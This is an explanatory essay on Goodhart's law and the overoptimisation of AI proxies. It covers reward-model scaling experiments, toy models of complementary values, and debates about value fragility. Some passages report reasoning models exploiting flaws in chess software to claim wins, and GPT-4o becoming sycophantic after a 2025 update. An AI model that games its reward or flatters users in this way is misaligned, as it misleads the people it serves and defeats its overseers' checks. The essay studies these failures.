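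Even when values are linear, with V a plain sum of light-tailed goods, selecting hard on the proxy will favour large errors over high V if the error is independent of V and heavy-tailed. Armstrong's claim that proxies would be harmless if values were linear therefore needs a further assumption about the errors.

The harm from falling back to the average depends on how good the average option is. For a chatbot, it is an ordinary answer from the starting model. For a system that can rearrange the world, it may be far worse than the world today. Marklund and colleagues assume that the vast majority of possible outcomes have almost no value and that the present world has much more. In their example, a robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal turns the world into something unrecognisable. If their assumption holds, even the weak form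 of Goodhart's law could be disastrous.

### Experiments with reward models

The best-known early measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored its answers.

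They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

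Here α measures the initial gain from optimising and β measures how quickly the gain wears off. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence.

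Gao and colleagues point out that independent, bell-shaped errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors V would always rise with the proxy. They attribute most of it to the extremal mechanism, in which optimised answers are unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer was better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

However, the falling curves are not good evidence of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence, meaning that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 experiment may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

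Some training methods use people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. As a stand-in for true value, they used how often the language model GPT-4 preferred the new answers to existing ones. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

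### Small decision problems

Karwowski and colleagues studied the same rise and fall in Markov decision processes, simplified worlds where an agent moves between states and collects rewards. In their geometric explanation, the agent's possible behaviours form a shape with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy each increase in a particular direction. An agent inside the shape can move in a direction that improves both. When it reaches a face, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

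For the school with ten free hours, optimising the proxy can make V rise and then fall, although V, the proxy and the budget are all linear and no error is enormous. Suppose V is 0.4x + 0.6y and the proxy is x + 0.5y. The school starts at (2, 3), with five hours wasted, so V is 2.6. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest takes it to about (5.3, 4.7), where no hours are wasted and V is 4.9. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along the frontier towards (10, 0), where V is 4.

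### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, and that human preferences are so complex that the error can grow in many ways. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

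Their premise that the tail is unknown is convincing, but it does not make the worst case likely. They write that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than V, but under the theorems they cite, V also keeps rising when V and the error have bell curves of the same width. If anything, the results from the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested suggest light tails.

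Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which more recent models found very large errors. Researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess program. When the models inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. These wins earned the highest possible score but were worthless as chess. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might stop applying once models could manipulate the proxy. The chess result confirms that such errors exist and that capable models look for them, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

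Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with newer models and asked how much the amount of data matters. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

The highest gold score that optimisation could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation between proxies when the labels were accurate, and about 95 to 96% when noise had reversed a third of them. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%.

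Their theory explains why. It treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the gain in gold score is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation can't raise this limit, because the data don't contain enough information to identify better answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the allowed divergence in line with that logarithm.

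The experiment measures how high the peak is, but not how far V falls beyond it. It also picks or reweights answers from a fixed chatbot instead of training a new one, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences for later work. The theory assumes that the gold scores follow a bell curve, so its success does not show what happens if a few errors are enormous.

### One score in place of many goods

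In the experiments with gold models, a fixed model gives each answer a single score, which serves as the answer's "true" value. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between these scores and what people want, including cases where an answer only appears good. The score also doesn't show any trade-offs the gold model makes between accuracy, clarity and kindness.

We therefore can't tell from a falling gold score whether human goods are complementary. Gao and colleagues note that their curves closely resemble some from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy models, where omitted goods compete for resources. But the school example produced a curve of the same general shape with linear values, and a heavy-tailed error can produce one without any trade-off between goods. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the goods separately and ask people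 how much of one would make up for the loss of another.

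## What happens when small trade-offs are repeated at scale

People's answers to that question may be accurate for small amounts but badly wrong for large ones. Someone might gladly give up one evening with friends for an evening of fun, but be lonely after doing so every week for a year. Armstrong writes w for the current world, and a and b for two small changes to it, such as a little more fun and a little less friendship. Suppose the changes cancel out, so that w + a + b is as good as w. He expects that w + 10⁶a + 10⁶b, where each change is a million times larger, will typically be worse than w, and perhaps much worse.

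If V is linear, the larger change must leave the world exactly as good as before, because its effect on V is a million times the effect of the pair of small changes, which is zero.

### A fair swap that turns bad

In the school example, making the same small trade-off three times can reduce value to zero. Suppose V is the square root of xy and the school starts at (4, 6). Moving two hours from everything else to tested knowledge gives (6, 4) and leaves V at 4.90. A second move gives (8, 2) and lowers V to 4, and a third gives (10, 0), where V is zero. If the goods substitute for each other more easily, with r = 0.5 in the earlier formula, V stays at 4.95 after the first move, then falls to 4.5 and 2.5. If value is linear with equal weights, V stays at 5 throughout.

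Armstrong doesn't prove his claim, but a short proof using only the ranking of states works for anyone who always prefers a blend of two different states to the worse of the two. The state after one swap is a blend of the starting state and the state after many swaps. If the final state were at least as good as the start, the state after one swap would be better than the start. But the first swap was fair, so the state after it is only as good as the start, and the final state must be worse.

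Some people don't prefer mixtures. If the school cares only about excelling at something, V might be the larger of x and y. The first swap from (4, 6) is still fair, but the second and third raise V from 6 to 8 and then to 10. Armstrong's "typically" allows for such cases.

The effect of repeated swaps depends on their total size relative to the initial amount of the good being given up. The number of swaps matters little by itself, since a million swaps of a millionth of an hour each move only one hour.

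### Fifty steps from a balanced start

Suppose the school starts at (5, 5) and moves t units from the second good to the first. The table shows the share of its starting value that the school loses under three forms of V. In the threshold model, V is x + y when y is at least 2, and zero otherwise.

| Units moved, t | State | Loss if V is the square root of xy | Loss if V is x + 2y | Loss in the threshold model |
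|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (5.1, 4.9) | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 | (6, 4) | 2% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | (7, 3) | 8% | 13% | 0% |
| 3 | (8, 2) | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | (9, 1) | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| 5 | (10, 0) | 100% | 33% | 100% |

Moving all five units takes fifty steps of 0.1. Someone who measured the loss from the first step and multiplied it by fifty would predict a total loss of 1% under the square root, but the true loss is 100%. Under x + 2y, the same method gives the right answer because the loss is the same at every step. In the threshold model, it gives a predicted loss of zero, as would measuring any other step up to the thirtieth.

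The linear school loses over thirty times as much on its first step as the school with complementary goods, so a trial of one small step would make the linear case look more dangerous.

Losses start small under the square root because (5, 5) is the best point on the frontier, and small moves away from a smooth maximum change the value very little. Near that point, the loss grows with the square of the distance t and is roughly t²/50 of the starting value. Moving ten times as far makes the loss about a hundred times as large, as the first two rows of the table show.

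Linear value can produce the same small initial loss if the frontier is curved. Suppose V is x + y and x² + y² can be at most 50, so that (5, 5) is again the best state. Lowering y from 5 to 4.9 loses 0.02% of V, just as it did with complementary goods on a straight frontier. But lowering y to zero loses only 29% of V, whereas with complementary goods it loses everything. Measuring the first step alone therefore can't show which of these losses a system is heading for.

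It also matters whether people compare the result of each step with the previous step or with the start. If the school with complementary goods stops as soon as a single step removes more than 1% of the original value, it will stop at the twenty-third step, having lost 11%. If it stops when the total loss since the start exceeds 1%, it will stop at the eighth. Without either check, the fiftieth step alone removes a fifth of the original value.

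### Starting from somewhere else

Few institutions start at the best point. If the school is already at (8, 2), moving another 0.1 reduces V by 1.9%, nearly a hundred times the loss for the same step from (5, 5). This larger loss is a much clearer warning, but it still understates the danger. Multiplying it by twenty gives a predicted loss of only 38%, even though twenty steps exhaust the second good.

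From (2, 8), the same step raises V by 1.8%, which encourages people to continue. In Neth's example of a university department, publishing more papers also improves research at first, but the department ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

### Slightly wrong exchange rates

Optimising a trade-off proxy repeats swaps in this way because the optimiser accepts any exchange that raises the score. Suppose the school's proxy is 1.01x + y, which overweights tested knowledge by 1% if the two goods matter equally. On the straight frontier, every hour moved to test preparation raises the proxy by 0.01, so the school ends at (10, 0). If the frontier is instead the curve x² + y² = 50, the same proxy leads only to about (5.02, 4.98), because beyond that point each gain in x requires giving up enough y to lower the proxy.

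The theorem by Cross and colleagues covers all trade-off proxies, including those whose exchange rates vary with the amount of each good. They call a proxy catastrophic at a given level if expected V ends at or below that level as optimisation pressure increases without limit, wherever the optimisation starts and however it proceeds. If the feasible set is bounded and V is continuous and rises with every good, a catastrophic trade-off proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has V at or below that level.

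One direction of the proof is simple. A trade-off proxy rises with every good, so its maximum must lie on the frontier. If every point there is worth more than the chosen level, optimising such a proxy cannot bring V down to that level. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues pick any point on the frontier and construct a surface that touches the feasible set only there. They then define a proxy that scores all states on the surface equally and all other feasible states lower.

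In the restaurant example, the machine has a budget for ingredients, and better ingredients cost more, so raising satisfaction means serving fewer meals. Even if a proxy counts satisfaction, optimising it can eliminate satisfaction when the proxy exaggerates the importance of meals, though not every exaggeration has this effect.

Suppose x is meals, y is satisfaction, and the frontier is the quarter circle x² + y² = 100. The proxy 10x + y has its maximum at about (9.95, 1), so a little satisfaction remains even when the proxy exaggerates the importance of meals tenfold. The proxy x + 0.004y³, however, has its maximum at (10, 0). This second proxy always rises with satisfaction, so a designer could truthfully describe it as a goal that includes satisfaction. But it gives the first few units so little weight that gaining them never makes up for the meals lost.

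### What this means for linear and complementary value

The theorem lets us work out how bad a trade-off proxy could be by finding the value of the worst point on the frontier. If V is linear and weights the school's two goods equally, every point on its straight frontier has the same value, so no trade-off proxy does any harm. If V is x + 2y, values along the frontier range from 10 to 20, so the worst trade-off proxy achieves half the best possible value.

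Linear value can still be fragile when one good matters far more than another. If V is x + 100y, the state (10, 0) is worth 1% of the best state, and optimising a proxy that reverses the weights leads to that state. So the claim that proxies are harmless when values are linear holds only if the proxy's trade-off rates are roughly right or the goods are similarly important.

With complementary goods, the ends of the frontier are worth little whatever the weights. The square root of xy narrowly fails the theorem's conditions because extra tested knowledge adds nothing when y is zero. Adding 0.01 points for each unit of either good fixes this. V is then 5.1 at (5, 5) and 0.1 at (10, 0), and some trade-off proxy leads to (10, 0). If neither good can fall below 1, the worst points on the frontier are (9, 1) and (1, 9), where V is 3.1, and no trade-off proxy can lead to a lower value.

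But the theorem proves only that such proxies exist and doesn't establish how likely they are. The proxy 10x + y is a more natural mistake than x + 0.004y³, and optimising it on the quarter circle achieves 77% of the best possible value if V is x + y, or 44% if V is the square root of xy. Cross and colleagues suggest estimating the risk by assuming that training favours simple proxies. They add that this estimate could be arbitrarily high or low, because which proxies count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

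The same reservation applies to their results on proxies that agree with V in nearly every state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People rate three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at zero. A proxy that copies the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1 is right about three quarters of the settings, yet an agent that maximises it will cause a crash. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could be wrong about only one in a million and still rate a crash highest. The harm here comes from one very large error rather than an accumulation of small ones. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds, but say that the proxy they construct is not particularly natural.

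### An over-agreeable chatbot

A chatbot can make the same small concession in a vast number of conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the chatbot praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

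By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see something was wrong with the model. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI writes that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Its early assessment was that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers.

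The school's numbers show how this is possible. Let x now be agreeableness and y candour, and let V be the square root of xy. Starting from (4, 6), a change that moves 1.9 units from candour to agreeableness raises V slightly, from 4.90 to 4.92. Three such changes would each pass if tested separately against the old model, but together they lead to (9.7, 0.3), where V is 1.7, about a third of its starting value.

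OpenAI also tested the combined model. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, so it can't show whether the hundredth agreeable answer is as good for that person as the first. Candour and encouragement are also plausibly complements, since people learn nothing about their work from the praise of an adviser who praises everything.

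The case is weaker evidence about how small harms accumulate than it may appear. OpenAI published no estimate of the harm, and its explanation is tentative. Users also noticed the problem within days, so many of the answers must have been plainly bad on their own. Scale helped expose the problem, because a fault that appears in millions of conversations quickly produces complaints. A slower decline in people's judgement or friendships would not have become apparent so quickly.

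### Many people or one life

According to OpenAI, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The harm from a repeated concession depends on whether it affects each of them once or the same people many times. Suppose everyone starts at (5, 5), and each concession moves 0.1 units from candour to agreeableness. The table shows the total loss in points from fifty concessions, if we add up different people's losses.

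| Form of V | One concession to each of fifty people | Fifty concessions to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of xy | 0.05 | 5 |
| x + 2y | 5 | 5 |
| Threshold model | 0 | 10 |

Who bears the losses doesn't affect the total if value is linear. If the goods are complementary, concentrating the losses on one person makes the total loss a hundred times larger than spreading them out would, and that person loses everything. When concessions are spread across more people, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of people, but each further concession is no worse than the last.

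The loss from one concession is tiny, but with one concession per person, 500 million people would lose 500,000 points in total under the square root, as much as 100,000 people have in all at (5, 5). Many philosophers deny that losses too small for anyone to notice can add up to something as bad as ruining a single life. Adding up the losses assumes that V is linear across people, even when it isn't linear within a life.

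Repeated concessions to one person accumulate only if they use up the lost good faster than it is restored. If friends and colleagues replace 0.1 units of candour a week, one concession a week does no lasting harm, but two a week exhaust the supply within a year. Heavy users are therefore at much greater risk than average use would suggest. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could add to this risk. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally.

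People also start from different positions. Someone at (8, 2) loses about 75 times as many points from one concession as someone at (5, 5), and in the threshold model loses everything. If one user in a thousand were that close to the threshold, a single concession to each user would push 500,000 people past it, while a survey of typical users would find no harm. OpenAI's concerns about the update included mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, which are likely to affect some people much more than others.

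Spreading the losses offers little protection when people share the good being lost. Suppose fifty colleagues ask the same chatbot about their drafts, and it is slightly too kind about each one. None of them loses much, but a manager choosing among the drafts needs honest feedback on all fifty. If each concession takes 0.1 units from a common stock of 5, the fifty together use it up, just as they would if one person had received them all. The variety of opinion in a society could decline in the same way if hundreds of millions of people took advice from a chatbot with a single default personality.

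## Whether failures cost more than successes gain

Errors can go in either direction. A chatbot might be too kind about one draft and too harsh about the next. If an extra unit of candour did as much good as a missing unit does harm, such errors would cancel out over many drafts. People who fear proxies often assume that failures do more harm than successes do good, so the errors don't cancel out. This could be true in three ways, only one of which requires value to be non-linear.

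### Three asymmetries

When value has diminishing returns, a shortfall reduces value by more than an equal surplus raises it. Suppose someone has 5 units of a good, and its value to her is the natural logarithm of the amount. Losing 4 units lowers that value by 1.61, while gaining 4 raises it by only 0.59. An even chance of either makes her worse off on average, and she should accept the gamble only if the chance of gaining is above 73%. If value is linear, the loss and the gain are equal. If returns increase, the gain is larger than the loss. For example, when value is the square of the amount, losing 4 units lowers it by 24 and gaining 4 raises it by 56.

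The largest possible loss may also exceed the largest possible gain. This depends on where people start, and it can happen even when value is linear. In Neth's linear example of happiness and beauty, a world with 3 units of each can gain at most 0.64 points but would lose 6 if it ended up with neither. A world that starts with neither can only improve.

Finally, some losses are irreversible. Suppose a school is considering closing its music department. Closing it would free time worth one point a year. The music is equally likely to be worth nothing or 1.8 points a year to the pupils, and the school will learn which after a year. Music is worth 0.9 points a year on average, so closing the department looks slightly better. The table compares two plans against keeping the department open for two years.

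| Plan | Expected gain if the school can reopen the department | Expected gain if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Close now | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If closing is permanent, the school should wait, even though every value in the example is linear. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty can reduce the net benefits of an activity that damages the environment, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat. The same reasoning applies to proxies. Someone who maximises a proxy as if it were correct has no reason to keep an option open in case people later learn that the option matters.

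### Shopping for a household

A simple model of shopping shows how diminishing returns affect errors in a proxy. An agent spends a fixed budget on several goods for a household. V is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts bought, with weights that add up to 1. The value of spending one more pound on a good is the good's weight divided by the money already spent on it. V is highest when this value is the same for every good, so the agent should divide the budget in proportion to the weights. A good with a weight of 0.6 gets 60% of the money, whatever its price.

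The agent has only estimates of the weights, and it divides the budget according to those. The household then loses

Σ (true weight) × ln(true weight ÷ estimated weight)

compared with the best plan, where Σ means adding up over all the goods. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated weights, the same measure that developers use to penalise a chatbot for straying from its starting model. It is zero if the two sets of weights match and positive otherwise.

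The next table gives the loss for a household with two equally important goods. The last column gives the budget cut that would do the same harm to a household whose agent had the right weights.

| Estimated weights | Loss in V | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 90:10 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 99:1 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 100:0 | No limit | 100% |

If V were instead a plain sum of the two goods, and they had the same price, none of these errors would reduce V, because each pound would add the same amount to V whichever good the agent bought.

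Overweighting a good can do more harm than underweighting one. Suppose there are ten equally important goods. If the agent underweights one of them tenfold, that good gets about 1% of the budget instead of 10%, and the household loses 0.14. If the agent overweights one tenfold, that good gets 53% of the budget and the other nine get about 5% each. The household loses 0.41 because the agent underfunds nine goods instead of one.

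There is some reason to doubt that forgetting a good causes an unlimited loss. Among ten equal goods, underrating one by a factor of a million causes a loss of only 1.28, which is less than the loss from the 99:1 error with two goods. The loss becomes unlimited only when the agent buys none of the good, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. People would certainly suffer without friendship, but it is much less certain that no amount of other goods could compensate for it.

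In this model, the household loses on average even if the agent is as likely to overrate a good as to underrate it by the same factor. With many goods, the average loss is roughly half the variance of the logarithm of the error. This is about 0.08 if estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and about 0.5 if they are typically wrong by a factor of 2.7.

### When the top choice stops being the best

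An agent with the wrong weights always does worse than one with the right weights, but it might still do better by maximising its estimates than by choosing some other way. To test this, the model's designers drew true weights at random and multiplied them by random errors to get the estimates. They then drew about a thousand random ways of dividing the budget, ranked these by estimated value, and averaged the true value at each rank over many repetitions.

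With moderate errors, where about a third of the estimates were wrong by a factor of more than 2.7, true value rose with the ranking all the way to the top. The budget ranked 200th from the bottom had an average true value of about −50, and the top one about −37. With large errors, where about a third of the estimates were wrong by a factor of more than 20, true value rose until about the 950th budget from the bottom and then fell sharply among the top 50. An agent with such poor estimates would do better to always choose the budget at the 95th percentile than the top-ranked one.

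The fall probably occurs because the budgets that score highest on badly wrong weights spend nearly everything on one or two goods, while budgets ranked slightly lower are more balanced. If value were linear and the goods cost the same, no budget would do better on average than spending everything on the good with the highest estimate, however large the errors, because a higher estimate would still make a higher true weight more likely. In this model, then, the harm from choosing the top option comes from diminishing returns, as Armstrong's explanation would suggest, but only when the errors are very large and the agent takes its estimates at face value.

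The fall was also greater when there were few goods and when they were similar in importance. The designers suspect that the number of goods matters partly because of how they ran the simulation. With many goods, hardly any random budgets come close to the best one for any set of weights, so even the top-ranked budget is not very extreme.

In a second model by the same designers, the agent must work out the shape of V as well as the weights. Each state of the world consists of five quantities, and a person ranks 20 example states, making small mistakes. The agent fits a formula to the ranking and uses it to choose among 1,000 new states. Over 100 runs, the agent's first choice was among the best 100 states about a quarter of the time, and among the worst 200 about as often.

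The designers point out that the agent did worse than chance at avoiding the worst fifth of states, since a random choice would land there only 20% of the time. With only 100 runs, however, a difference between 25% and 20% could easily be luck. The evidence that the agent beats chance at reaching the best tenth is firmer, since a random choice would land there only 10% of the time. The agent is therefore more likely than a random choice to pick an excellent state, and at least about as likely to pick a terrible one. In the model, good and bad states are mirror images of each other, so this gamble is probably worth taking. It would not be if terrible states were much further below the average than excellent ones are above it.

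### Values that a proxy serves too well

Armstrong questions whether there is any general reason to expect the worse outcome. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, he separates the claim that maximising a proxy raises V less than maximising V would, which is true almost by definition, from the claim that V eventually falls as the proxy rises, which need not be true.

For any V that a proxy betrays, Armstrong defines a second possible true value:

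V′ = 2 × proxy − V

Under ordinary conditions, the proxy, V and V′ are all about equal. When V starts to fall, V′ rises more than twice as fast as the proxy. The table applies this to the school with ten free hours, using tested knowledge as the proxy and the square root of xy as V.

| State | Proxy | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (6, 4) | 6 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
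| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Someone who knew only that the proxy had matched true value at (5, 5) could not tell which of the last two columns to expect. Armstrong concludes, as he did in 2019, that people who expect proxies to fail must be relying on something else they know about human values.

He also gives an example he considers more natural, in which someone's true value is the total or average welfare of everyone and her proxy is the welfare of whoever is worst off. More generally, true value grows faster than any proxy that is a flattened version of it, such as its logarithm. One reader objected that true value and its logarithm lead to the same choices when outcomes are certain, so nobody gains from the difference.

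The same reader proposed a better example, in which V is x² + y and the proxy is x. In the school, V is 10 at (0, 10) and falls to 9.75 after the first half hour of test preparation. It then rises to 12 at (2, 8) and 100 at (10, 0). The reader compared this to a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy, where skill at the expert's strategy matters more as a player improves. Because V has increasing returns to x, optimising the proxy lowers V at first but raises it when taken further.

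### Replies to the reverse problem

One reply accused Armstrong of cheating by defining V′ in terms of the proxy, which guarantees that V′ follows it. The reply pointed out that people normally choose a proxy because they can't measure what they want. Armstrong answered that the relation is symmetrical, because V also equals twice the proxy minus V′. A critic objected that if V is human flourishing and the proxy is GDP, then V′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which is a more complicated thing to want. Armstrong thought it was only slightly more complicated, since GDP is easy to define.

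V′ has a stranger feature than its complexity. If a proxy leaves out a good, V′ falls whenever there is more of that good, because V rises while the proxy stays the same. A school that held V′ would think its pupils were worse off with every extra hour of music or play. People may not know how much friendship is worth, but they know it isn't bad. That is enough to reject V′ for a subset proxy that leaves out only good things, whatever the curvature of V.

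Another reply treated Goodhart's law as an observation. Goodhart and others had seen many measures diverge harmfully from their goals after becoming targets, but none diverge helpfully. Someone answered that this one-sided pattern must have a cause, so Armstrong's question remains open. The pattern may also be less one-sided than it looks, because people are more likely to investigate a measure when it fails than when it does more good than expected.

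A third reply is that the extremal mechanism is a possible cause. Under unfamiliar conditions, the link between the proxy and V breaks by default, and V returns to its average. Some links have a deeper basis. For example, an object's mass would stay closely related to its number of protons and neutrons until the object became heavy enough to form a black hole. Armstrong called this classification useful. But a return to the average does harm only if the present is better than average, so this reply relies on the asymmetry between how far things can fall and how far they can rise.

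The last reply compares a proxy to a rifle aimed an inch to the right of the bullseye. Preferring V′ is like moving the bullseye to wherever the bullets landed, which nobody can do in advance. A small error in aim still scores well, but forgetting a whole dimension, such as the distance at which the bullet should stop, is disastrous. In the household model, likewise, slightly wrong weights cause tiny losses, while leaving goods out causes very large ones.

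### Which proxies need the asymmetry

For a trade-off proxy, V and its mirror image can both be ordinary. Suppose the school knows that the weights on tested knowledge and everything else are 0.4 and 0.6, but not which is which. Its proxy gives far too much weight to tested knowledge, and maximising it moves the school from (5, 5) to (9, 1). The table shows the change in V.

| Form of V | Tested knowledge has weight 0.4 | Tested knowledge has weight 0.6 | Average |
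|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the goods | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of their logarithms | −0.73 | −0.29 | −0.51 |

If value is linear, the proxy is as likely to help as to harm, and by the same amount, which is the symmetry Armstrong describes. If value is logarithmic, the school loses in both cases, even when tested knowledge is the more important good. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason for pessimism about proxies that count every good but get the weights wrong. Proxies that leave goods out can do harm without this asymmetry, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, where V is a plain sum.

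Armstrong himself suggests that value may be fragile because people tend to describe the world in simple quantities, such as the amount of each good. Value would be much less fragile if they used quantities that stay close to the lowest of several goods. For example, a school whose proxy was the smaller of x and y would end at (5, 5). But to choose such a proxy, the school would already need to know which goods belong in it.

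### Errors that an optimiser seeks out

Another asymmetry arises whatever the shape of V. The AI safety researcher Christiano (2020) points out in *Hedonic asymmetries* that when a machine learns from rewards, a reward that is too high can do more harm than one that is too low. The machine avoids a harmless behaviour that earns too low a reward, but it seeks out a harmful behaviour that earns too high a reward, so even a very rare error of the second kind can be catastrophic.

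Suppose a school chooses among a hundred timetables, whose true values run from 0.1 to 10 in steps of 0.1. If it mistakenly rates the best one at zero, it picks the second best and loses 0.1. If it mistakenly rates the worst one at 11, it picks that one and loses 9.9. The second loss is 99 times the first, and non-linear values play no part in the difference. The difference does depend on there being many good options. A reader of Christiano's essay noted that both kinds of error are harmful if few options lead to success. If only one of the hundred timetables worked and the rest were worth nothing, the school would lose as much by failing to recognise it as by overrating one of the others.

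Christiano uses the argument to explain why it seems much easier to imagine terrible lives than wonderful ones. Pleasure and pain evolved as rewards, and an animal that found an easy source of pleasure would stop doing the things that help it to reproduce. Animals therefore evolved boredom and a distaste for meaningless pleasures, but there was no comparable pressure to limit suffering. If this is right, people's sense that the worst outcomes are further from the present than the best may be a poor guide to what is possible. Christiano expects that people will eventually be able to create extremely good worlds, though he accepts that the evolved limits on pleasure could be impossible to overcome.

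The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* disputes a related argument, that suffering seems to matter more than happiness only because a fatal injury reduces an animal's number of offspring by more than a single mating increases it. The essay accepts that avoiding the worst outcomes probably mattered more to our ancestors from moment to moment. But it denies that the best pleasures and the worst suffering must have equal value, even if they are equally intense, because suffering is an urgent problem for whoever feels it, and lacking a pleasure is not a problem if nobody misses it. It adds that evolution may have biased people the other way, by giving them a strong wish to go on existing almost regardless of what they must endure.

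The essay's main example is that treating happiness and suffering symmetrically would in theory justify torturing some people for the pleasure of others. This is a strong objection to adding up value across people, but it is weaker evidence against symmetry itself, because someone could reject the torture and still think that a great pleasure makes up for an equally great pain within her own life. The essay also observes that most people have never come close to the worst suffering or the greatest pleasure, so their inexperience is not a reason to favour symmetry.

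Psychologists widely accept that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, though Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, argues that they should give up this principle. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that failures reduce welfare more than successes increase it, because it concerns how much influence bad events have, and people can react strongly to things that matter little. A harsh comment may occupy someone for a week without reducing their welfare more than a kind comment would have increased it.

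## Whether human values are in fact complementary

Nobody has measured V over anything like the range of states that a powerful optimiser could reach. People who think human values are non-linear rely mainly on thought experiments in which a world that lacks one important thing seems nearly worthless, however good it is otherwise. Economic indices and surveys add some evidence, but these cover much smaller differences between states.

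### Futures that lack one thing

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known cases in *Value is Fragile* (2009). In each, a mind with every human value but one shapes the whole future. The first mind lacks boredom, so it replays one highly optimised experience forever. The second cares about the feelings people most enjoy, but not about what those feelings are about. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure the third case is possible.

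He concludes that some dimensions of value, though not all, are so important that losing just one of them would make the future worthless. Defenders of this view compare it to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

The cases support different kinds of non-linearity. Boredom involves diminishing returns. Suppose n replays of an experience are worth √n, and V adds up the values of different experiences. A hundred replays of one experience are then worth 10, while a hundred different experiences are worth 100. But the different experiences are good substitutes for each other, since losing any one of the hundred lowers V by only 1%. Consciousness is closer to a complementary good, because no number of discoveries makes up for its absence.

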